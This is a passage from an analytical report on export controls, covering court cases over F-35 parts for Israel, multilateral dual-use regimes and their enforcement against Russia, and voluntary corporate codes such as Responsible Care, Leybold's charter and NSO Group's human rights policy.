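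The Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind the exception. The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, which would undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. Ministers treated the exception as a decision outside the criteria and did not argue that the parts passed the clear-risk test. They relied on a sentence in the 2021 statement that allows for specific measures announced to Parliament, which left them a lawful way to set the promise aside, provided they did so openly.

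Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception in court. The High Court rejected the case in June 2025, holding that British courts could not apply the treaties because Parliament had not made them part of domestic law. It also held that it could not test the decision against the criteria, because the minister had not claimed to be applying them. GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO's challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* reports that the judges accepted the government faced a "blunt choice" between the exception and leaving the programme. In rejecting another of Al-Haq's arguments, the judges said that suspending the parts would not remove the grave risk to life in Gaza, a point similar to exporters' argument that somebody else will sell.

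In November 2025 the appeal judges refused Al-Haq permission to take the case further. GLAN, a legal group that supported Al-Haq, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the judges never found the exception compatible with humanitarian law. They decided only that the question was not one for the courts.

Al-Haq says its lawsuit nevertheless contributed to the suspension of the other licences. This is possible, since Al-Haq sued in December 2023, nine months before the decision. But Britain elected a new government in July 2024, and the war had caused far more destruction by the time of the decision, so the lawsuit's contribution is unknown.

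The Dutch government faced a similar question about the same aircraft, with a different result. The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs that store American-supplied F-35 parts for delivery to countries that fly the aircraft, according to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*. A 2016 licence with no end date allowed deliveries to several countries, including Israel. The trade minister reconsidered the licence after October 2023 but left it in place. The Dutch organisations Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. They lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeal court ordered the government to stop the deliveries, and the minister amended the licence accordingly.

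The government appealed. The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) ruled on 3 October that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. The minister had to decide again within six weeks, and the ban stayed in force in the meantime. Because Dutch law ties export licences to the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU Common Position, he could not allow the deliveries if he found a clear risk of serious violations. According to PAX's *Crucial victory*, the government then kept the ban, and no F-35 parts have gone directly from the Netherlands to Israel since February 2024.

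Both governments had promised to refuse licences where there was a clear risk. The outcomes differed in large part because domestic law allowed Dutch judges, but not British ones, to hold a minister to the criteria. The supply chain may also have contributed. Deliveries from a Dutch warehouse have a known destination, whereas British parts enter a common pool, so the Dutch could stop supplying Israel without leaving the programme. Other hubs could make up for the Dutch ban, in which case the ban changed what the Netherlands shipped but not what Israel received.

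The Dutch ruling also gives a minister who wants exports to continue an odd incentive not to reconsider existing licences. A minister has no duty to reconsider a licence when circumstances change, but one who does so must use the binding criteria, as Verfassungsblog (2025) also notes.

Germany restricted arms exports to Israel without a court order. On 8 August 2025, after Israel's security cabinet approved a plan to take over Gaza City, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would approve no exports of military equipment that Israel could use in Gaza until further notice. After a ceasefire in October, the government lifted the restriction on 24 November and went back to deciding case by case. Because deliveries can follow a licence by months or years, a pause of about fifteen weeks may only have delayed some of them.

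## Dual-use control regimes that rest on consensus

Governments coordinate their licensing of dual-use items, such as chemicals used in both pesticides and nerve gas, through four informal groups called regimes. The regimes are not based on a treaty and cannot penalise members. Their control lists are far more precise than the EU's arms criteria, but members add an item only if all of them agree.

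### Lists, licences and refusals

All four regimes are politically binding, as Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes*. Members agree on guidelines and lists, and each government applies them through its own laws.

| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Members at the end of 2022 | Russia a member? | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | 48 | Yes | Yes |
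| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons, and the means of making them | 43 | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 35 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use items | 42 | Yes | No |

Two of the regimes began after events that embarrassed supplier governments. These governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. Australia started the Australia Group after a UN investigation found that Iraq had made the chemical weapons it used in its war with Iran from materials and equipment bought in several Western states.

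Technical experts propose a new control, for example that any machine tool above a certain precision should need an export licence. The regime's members adopt the proposal at their yearly plenary meeting if none of them objects. Each government then writes the control into its national law, and its licensing office decides on each application. The other members cannot overturn that decision.

Listing an item does not ban its sale. EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the total. The missile regime gives firmer guidance than the others on its most dangerous category, missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members should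 apply an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" to exports of these and depart from it only rarely.

The regimes treat undercutting differently. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group tell each other about refusals and are supposed to consult the refusing government before approving an essentially identical sale. Wassenaar members promise only to report certain sales of this kind after approving them.

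In the EU these promises have a firmer legal basis. *A Common European Export Policy for Defence and Dual-Use Items?* (Schmitt, 2001) contrasts the Code of Conduct on arms with the EU's dual-use regulation, which turns the regimes' lists into law in every member state. Since 2000 the regulation has also included the Code's procedure against undercutting, which leaves the final decision to each government. Governments must therefore require a licence for the same goods, but they can disagree about who should receive the goods.

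The need for consensus can also block a looser rule. The United States wanted the missile regime to relax its treatment of large drones but could not get every partner to agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would unilaterally treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive items. No partner could prevent this, because the guidelines were only politically binding.

### CoCom and the Toshiba machine tools

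During the Cold War, the Western allies had a stricter system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which also had no treaty. It kept lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet Union, its allies or China, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, reports that CoCom's operations were largely hidden from the public because governments feared criticism at home for taking part.

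This secrecy makes CoCom an awkward case for Erickson's theory that governments keep their promises because voters might learn of a breach. Its members had other reasons to comply. They faced a common enemy and depended on American protection, and a 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents routinely granted exceptions.

In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape ship propellers along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982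 and 1983.

In late 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case reopened only when American officials pressed Japan and Norway with evidence of their own, arguing that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track.

The consequences in 1987 and 1988 were severe, but CoCom imposed none of them:

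- Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives, who received suspended sentences. The company paid a fine of two million yen, and the ministry barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year.
- The chairman and the president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned.
- Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five.
- The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred federal agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from the parent companies.

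The contract was worth about $17 million, while Toshiba sold billions of dollars' worth of goods a year in the United States. If Toshiba Machine had foreseen the penalty, the cost of exposure in the earlier inequality would have far exceeded the profit. But Congress devised the penalty after the breach, so it could deter only later sales.

How much damage the sale did is disputed. Some Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police found that firms in several other CoCom countries had also sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools or controllers. These findings suggest that CoCom's controls failed more widely than the Toshiba scandal implied, so the Soviet Union might have improved its propellers even if Toshiba Machine had obeyed the rules.

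CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They dissolved CoCom in 1994 but agreed to keep their controls in place until the new body was ready. Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement gave members no veto over individual exports and did not target named countries. It also admitted Russia, although CoCom had been set up against the Soviet Union. Casey notes that some members of Congress doubted from the start that such a body could coordinate controls on other countries.

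### Whether the regimes changed trade

Two statistical studies bear on the regimes' effect, but neither measures it directly. *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (Fuhrmann 2008) examines licensed American exports of dual-use items to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. Fuhrmann expected the United States to sell more to countries it protected and less to countries that threatened it. Democracies received more, but countries that had acquired or were seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons did not necessarily receive less.

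That result may not mean that the controls failed, even though their main purpose was to prevent the spread of such weapons. States with weapons programmes in those years ranged from Iraq to Israel, and the United States did not want to treat the two alike. A government building a weapon also wants more of these goods than other buyers do, so it could import ordinary amounts even after many refusals. Fuhrmann's study covers one exporter, which belonged to every regime then in existence, so it cannot show what the United States would have sold without them.

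In *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) studied membership itself, using trade between pairs of countries from 1965 to 2010. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade mainly from the size of two economies and the distance between them, to estimate how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the same regime. The increase was sizeable, about as large as the effect of a preferential trade agreement, though it varied between regimes.

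One explanation is that governments make it easier to sell sensitive goods to countries with similar controls. Schmitt reports that a general licence under the EU's 2000 regulation freed about 95 per cent of dual-use items for export to a group of allied and friendly countries. If easier trade is a reward for membership, a careless government could lose its partners' trust, and easier licensing with it, even without a formal penalty.

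The estimate covers all goods, however, so it does not show whether members sold fewer listed items to outsiders. Selection is also a problem, because countries that join export control regimes tend to be joining other Western institutions too. Fan and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix* lists 33 countries as entering Wassenaar in 1996, when trade in much of Europe was already changing because communist rule had ended. This makes it hard to separate Wassenaar's effect from that of other events in the mid-1990s.

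### The exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is better evidence of what a rule can do, because India faced a ban for years and then the ban ended. In 1992 the members agreed to supply reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that had placed all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were exempt. India had never signed that treaty and kept part of its programme for weapons, so it could not buy from the members.

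Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001 despite the ban, citing an exception for safety, and nearly all the other members objected. But most suppliers observed the ban, and India mined too little uranium for its own reactors, so they ran at about half their capacity in 2008–09.

By then the United States wanted India as a strategic partner and had promised in 2005 to open nuclear trade with it. American law and the Group's rules both prevented this, so Congress changed the law and Washington asked the Group for an exception. Governments including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted, and a first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. On 6 September, after India had repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, the Group's 45 members approved the exception by consensus. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection.

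India then imported uranium, and by 2011–12 its reactors were running at nearly 80 per cent of capacity. New Indian mines explain some of the recovery, but the change after 2008 suggests that the ban had kept a good deal of fuel from India, and so had affected what suppliers shipped.

The rule gave way when the United States, the strongest member, wanted an exception for India, a valued partner. Any of the governments that had doubts could have blocked the exception, but none was willing to defy Washington alone over a promise that carried no penalty. Supporters argued that the exception drew India closer to the rules, and India did later join the three other regimes, in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Critics replied that other states would expect the same treatment. China, which had joined the Group in 2004, later built two more reactors in Pakistan, which had not accepted full inspections either,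 and said that an agreement made before it joined covered them. Other members disputed this, but the Group had no means of stopping the sale.

### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 divided members of the same regimes. Russia chaired the missile regime at the time. Most partners stopped working with the Russian chair, who still made an official visit to Belarus on the regime's behalf within a week of the invasion. Neither the missile regime nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group could agree on a public statement that year. The Australia Group, the only regime without Russia, condemned the invasion.

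Technical work continued, but Russia could now veto any control that its opponents proposed. SIPRI reports that Russian objections kept several proposed items off the Wassenaar list. Members still agreed on small changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Russia and Ukraine were both still among the 42 members. Members can also veto admissions, and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Moscow was blocking Montenegro.

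The Wassenaar Arrangement allows governments to control items that are not on its list. Until recently, though, American allies controlled few other items, as Wolf and Weinstein point out, so a single member's objection could leave an item uncontrolled in most of the countries that made it. According to WorldECR (2024), American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one".

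The United States and some allies ended up with parallel control lists. In September 2024 Washington added controls that it had developed with allies outside the regimes' own process. The rule requires a licence for these items worldwide but includes a licence exception linked to partners' equivalent controls (Covington, *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls*, 2024). Countries that adopt similar rules can receive the goods with less paperwork, a reward much like the easier licensing among regime members.

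The European Commission could amend the EU's list only to match commitments that governments had accepted as members of the regimes, and Russia had blocked such commitments in Wassenaar. According to the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), all 27 member states told the Commission in May 2025 that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as enough to act on, although Wassenaar itself had not put the items on its list.

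| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The Commission proposes uniform EU controls on items blocked in the regimes |
| September 2024 | The United States introduces its controls with allies |
| May 2025 | All EU governments accept the additional commitments |
| November 2025 | The EU's first controls on items not agreed in a regime take effect |
| December 2025 | Britain adopts similar controls |
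| November 2026 | The EU extends its additional list |

Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the EU gave the new entries "500" numbers, which distinguish them from items the regimes had agreed on. The British controls, described in Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), use the same numbering. The 2026 additions include equipment for making advanced chips and some of the chips, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

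The Commission's proposal took almost 22 months to become law, so leaving out Russia did not make agreement quick. Meanwhile, some EU governments had introduced their own controls. The dual-use regulation allows other member states to require a licence for anything on these national lists, which the Commission publishes together. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports the most recent compilation. A buyer refused in one member state could still turn to another that had not used this power. A uniform list closes that gap inside the EU, but Wassenaar members outside the new arrangements have made no promise about the additional items.

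### Goods that reached Russia anyway

The controls that Western governments and their allies imposed on Russia in 2022 started from the regimes' lists but went far beyond them. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later drew up a common list of the goods that mattered most to Russian weapons, such as the chips that Ukrainian investigators had found in missiles and drones. By 2024 the list covered 50 customs codes.

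Direct exports of these goods from the countries with controls fell steeply. Researchers have used three methods to estimate how much of this trade resumed by other routes, and each method has its own weakness.

Russian customs records name the seller, manufacturer and country of dispatch for each shipment. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Kyiv School of Economics, 2024) estimates from these records that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. Imports of a broader group of components useful to the military were down 29 per cent. Imports had fallen sharply in the months after the invasion before recovering as traders found new routes, mainly through China and Hong Kong.

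In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) compared EU, British and US exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned products to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia. Exports of the sanctioned products rose faster. General trade growth should have raised exports of both groups, so the difference probably reflects goods on their way to Russia. The method misses any goods that left Europe with false papers, and it cannot follow a shipment across the Russian border.

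The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the average price of controlled goods sold to Russia by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia may have switched to more expensive models, which would explain part of the difference.

The Kyiv figures measure value, so the price rise means that quantities fell by more than the figures show. For example, if Russia's spending on priority goods fell by 10 per cent while prices rose by 50 per cent, Russia would have received 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 of the earlier quantity, a fall of 40 per cent. The effect of the controls would be larger still if the war had raised Russia's demand for these goods, since imports would otherwise have grown. But the customs codes are so broad that a code covering the processors in guided missiles also covers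 those in washing machines, so some of the fall may have been in harmless goods.

China is Russia's main alternative supplier and belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it never promised to apply the Wassenaar list. The US government said in 2024 that about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports came from China. Controls by a large group of exporters made microelectronics scarcer and more expensive for Russia, but could not cut off the supply while a major producer stayed outside the group.

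## Corporate codes and compliance programmes

Company staff carry out the export rules that governments write. A company worried about risky customers can build a compliance programme, a set of internal procedures for screening customers and obeying export rules. It can also adopt a principle that rules out some sales the law allows. If the law requires a licence for vacuum pumps above a certain speed, a compliance programme makes sure that sales staff apply for one. A principle might lead the company to refuse to sell even a slower pump, which needs no licence, to a laboratory it considers risky.

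Arms manufacturers such as Germany's Rheinmetall advertise that they take responsibility, but the vast majority of research on responsibility in the arms trade concerns the states that regulate it, according to E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*. The best measurements of a voluntary company code come from the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

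The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, created the Responsible Care code in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for their rivals' accidents. Jennifer Nash compared such codes across American industries and found that trade associations imposed them only where the public thought the industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

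Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which set out ten principles and more than 100 management practices but no performance targets. The section on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but in the first decade it never did.

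King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, set out two predictions about self-regulation programmes. Members might embarrass laggards at meetings, absorb new values and share good methods, and so cut pollution faster than other companies. Alternatively, poor performers might join for cover, because membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell a dirty company from a clean one. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often bears the consequences of failing to self-regulate, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

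American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, so King and Lenox could test the predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

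Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were confident that the code had not sped up improvement, but less sure whether it had slowed it.

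The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. But companies outside Responsible Care accounted for the faster improvement, while members kept improving at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

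The earlier inequality was based on the assumption that being caught does more harm to a company that has made a promise, because breaking its word makes it look hypocritical. Responsible Care may have had the opposite effect, because a company accused of causing damage could point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare this to insurance. If they are right, a firm with a poor record has more reason to join than a firm with a good one.

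### Outside audits and inspectors

Economists later studied Responsible Care using records on 3,278 plants and methods meant to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The same economists found that members had fewer accidents, with estimates of 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants by one method and 0.66 fewer by another. Codes may reduce accidents more easily than routine emissions because accidents are visible and expensive for the company that has them, while emissions mostly harm other people.

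In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King recalls that the industry resisted the criticism at first, then changed the initiative's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He also reported early signs that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste.

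From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

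Neither result rules out a small effect from the audits, because large yearly swings in emissions and accidents could hide it. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows the required procedures may certify it even if its pollution has not fallen. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Its figures cover only members, so they cannot show what the code contributed.

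King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs the institute. The institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

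Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how regulators affect whether American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act keep promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had promised without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

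If exporters behave in the same way, a code should work best at companies that licensing officers already inspect, and worst at those with the most to change. The effect of the threat of punishment is harder to interpret, because most exporters with strict codes adopted them after a scandal, government pressure or, like Leybold, both.

### Leybold's charter

During the 1970s and 1980s, Leybold, a German manufacturer of vacuum pumps and furnaces, supplied nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were not under international inspection. Some of its products are dual-use items that can help a country enrich uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors linked two of its welding machines to Iraq's secret enrichment programme.

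Leybold denied that its officials had knowingly supplied a weapons programme, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecution. Inspectors at first believed that the welding machines had fittings made for enrichment equipment, but later accepted as plausible the company's reply that these were standard fittings for holding tubes. On another deal, Albright (2002), the founder of an American research group on nuclear weapons, argues in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* that Leybold officials knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. He cites an Iraqi official's report of a visit in the 1980s as clear evidence. Iraq did not buy the foundry from Leybold.

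Several pressures on the company came before it changed its policy:

- During the 1980s American officials criticised Leybold openly, and by its own account bad publicity cost it significant business in Japan and the United States.
- In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it installed new managers, who made export policy a priority.
- Germany tightened its export laws and made each exporting company name a senior executive who would answer personally for illegal exports. At Leybold this was the chief executive, Horst Heidsieck.
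- In December 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency publicly named Leybold among the manufacturers of equipment for Iraq's enrichment programme, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

The board announced the Leybold Charter three months later, in March 1992. Law, scandal and lost customers all preceded it, and we cannot tell from the dates which mattered most.

The company had already opened a central export control office in May 1991 and built a compliance programme that covered every stage of a sale, from the first price request to shipment. Staff filled in a form at each stage. One form had 26 questions, including whether the customer offered unusually good terms and whether it kept Leybold's employees out of parts of its plant. The shipping department could not release a product without a signature from the export control office, even for a customer in Germany.

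The charter went beyond the programme. Leybold promised not to supply goods or services, even when the law allowed it, if it had reason to believe that the customer would use them to develop nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The promise covered countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states that had not accepted full international inspection or were sensitive for other reasons.

Leybold refused two sales under its charter in 1992. In one, Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center asked for spare parts for about 100 pumps that Leybold had supplied over 20 years. German law allowed the sale, but Leybold refused. Bernhard Herkert, the head of its export control office, wrote to Soreq that the company now turned down customers in countries without full inspections. Soreq had protested that no other supplier made compatible parts and that some of the pumps might stop working permanently.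 The chance that a rival would supply the buyer, as used in the inequality, was therefore close to zero, which made the refusal unusually effective.

Leybold also refused to start up a vacuum furnace it had already sold to India's Department of Atomic Energy for civilian use. Indian officials accused it of breaking its contract and warned that they might stop doing business with it. It eventually paid a substantial penalty. In its letter to India, Leybold mentioned the country's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but also that American authorities had "strongly advised against" the work, although they had no jurisdiction over it. Leybold had a subsidiary and customers in the United States, so commercial caution may explain this refusal just as well as principle does.

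These letters are better evidence than most on voluntary promises. The Israeli order was lawful, the customer wanted the goods, and the company put its reasons for refusing in writing, so it would almost certainly have filled the order without the policy. The evidence on Leybold's other sales is thinner. Albright and Gray (1993), in *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*, relied largely on a visit to the company's headquarters and interviews with its officials. Herkert told them that his office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders, but Albright and Gray do not say how many it turned down. The company estimated that it had lost tens of millions of Deutschmarks in business and expected to earn more than that elsewhere. Some American officials still called its new policy hypocritical.

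Buyers tried to get round the refusals. After Leybold turned down one order for India, a trading company in Bangkok and then a firm in Moscow sent the same request. Leybold spotted both because it kept a database of such requests. It had more trouble finding out who its customers really were, because much of what the German and American governments knew about front companies was secret.

Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017), a form for customers to sign, states that the charter is still in force and applies whether or not a delivery needs official approval. By then the promise had lasted 25 years, but the form does not show how often the company refuses a sale because of it.

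### The nuclear exporters' principles

In October 2008 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, brought together the main exporters of nuclear power plants to write a common code. Several countries with little or no experience of nuclear power were considering buying reactors. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF, 2020), representatives of eleven companies finished the text by autumn 2010 after seven rounds of talks. They postponed the announcement after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and used the delay to consider the accident's early lessons. In September 2011 nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the principles, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011).

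The companies expected to gain from a better reputation. No scandal over a particular reactor sale forced them to act, and no government ordered them to. In JAIF's *NuPoC as Corporate Responsibility* (2020), the initiative's supporters argue that companies in other industries keep such promises because they "do well by doing the right thing". Manufacturers' sources in Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* called the announcement "beneficial to sales" because it would reassure countries planning their first reactors.

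The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) ask companies to satisfy themselves, before signing a contract, that the customer's country has, or is developing, the laws and institutions to run a reactor safely, and that by the time the fuel arrives it will have a scheme to compensate the public for an accident. Export licences have traditionally concentrated on weapons, so these clauses could in theory stop a sale that a government would permit.

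The principles add much less on nuclear weapons. Companies promise to export in line with their national laws, to pay special attention to the peaceful use of what they sell, and to tell their government, and other companies where appropriate, about serious concerns. If a customer's country tests a nuclear weapon, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty or obstructs inspectors, the company consults its government and follows its instructions. Leybold's charter, by contrast, allowed the company to refuse a sale even if the government approved it.

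The principles are voluntary and "create no legal duty". The companies met periodically to review their progress, but the text provides for no outside audit or penalty. Competition law also constrained the companies. Lawyers monitored the discussions to keep rivals from exchanging sensitive commercial information, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could raise the same legal problem. King and Lenox likewise name antitrust rules as one reason trade associations seldom punish their members.

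The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suspended its project on a code of conduct for reactor exporters in 2016. The last list of adopters, in *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, has twelve names and includes no Chinese company. The code therefore did not cover the exports that other governments contested most in that period, China's reactor sales to Pakistan. Carnegie's account gives no example of a company turning down or changing a contract because of the principles. Even if a company did so, it would be hard to separate its restraint from its government's, because reactor exports need official approval.

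### NSO Group and the limits of a company's own policy

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, spyware that lets a government agency read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. Israel's defence ministry licenses its exports. In September 2019 NSO published a human rights policy that it said followed the UN Guiding Principles. The company promised to assess customers before a sale and to investigate reports of misuse.

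This policy also followed a scandal. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had been publishing evidence since 2016 of attempts to infect dissidents' and journalists' phones with Pegasus. Novalpina Capital, a private equity firm that had bought into NSO earlier in 2019, had promised human rights groups that it would bring the company into line with the UN principles.

Misuse of Pegasus continued after NSO introduced its policy. In July 2021 Amnesty International published forensic evidence of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists, with some traces from that month. An agency that misused Pegasus in 2021 might have bought it before the policy existed, so the evidence does not show that NSO approved a bad sale under the policy. But the policy also covered existing customers, and NSO could cut off their access.

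In a transparency report published a few weeks before Amnesty's findings, NSO said that human rights reviews had led it to reject more than $300 million in sales opportunities, and that it had ended contracts over misuse. Outsiders cannot check these claims because NSO does not name its customers. Leybold's refusals are easier to verify because the customers' letters became public.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The department found that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. NSO replied that its compliance programme had already led it to stop working with agencies that misused its products.

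About three weeks later the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The American penalty probably contributed, and that summer's revelations may have too. Either way, a government narrowed the market, two years after NSO adopted its own policy.

### American chips in Russian weapons

Companies can also obey the law and still lose track of their products. In September 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned four American chipmakers, Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments, because Ukrainian investigators kept finding their chips in Russian missiles and drones. The companies had stopped selling to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine and the new export controls, and the public embarrassment over the recovered chips came later.

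The subcommittee's majority staff concluded that the companies had done too little to stop their chips reaching Russia through third countries. Chipmakers sell much of their output to distributors, which resell it to other firms. The staff criticised the companies for weak oversight of these distributors and for not auditing their export controls often enough.

The companies answered that they did not sell to Russia and opposed the use of their products in its weapons. The witness for Texas Instruments told the senators that any shipments of its chips to Russia were illicit and unauthorised. Many of the recovered parts were cheap, general-purpose chips that also go into household appliances, and several resellers may have handled them before they reached an arms factory.

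A chip found in a missile is also ambiguous evidence, because the manufacturer may have sold it years before the invasion. Date markings can rule this out for some parts, but they don't show which distributor supplied them. The customs records discussed earlier measure the flow better, though they don't show how much of it a more careful manufacturer would have stopped.

Leybold's methods would be hard for a chip company to copy. A furnace seller deals directly with the buyer, can ask 26 questions about the plant and may return to service the machine. A company that sells millions of small chips through distributors may never learn who uses them, and its buyers rarely need spare parts or repairs. The chip company can still audit its distributors and stop supplying those whose customers look suspicious, as the Senate staff wanted.

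### Leaving Russia

The invasion also led over 1,000 companies to announce publicly that they were curtailing operations in Russia beyond what sanctions required, according to a count by Yale researchers led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld.

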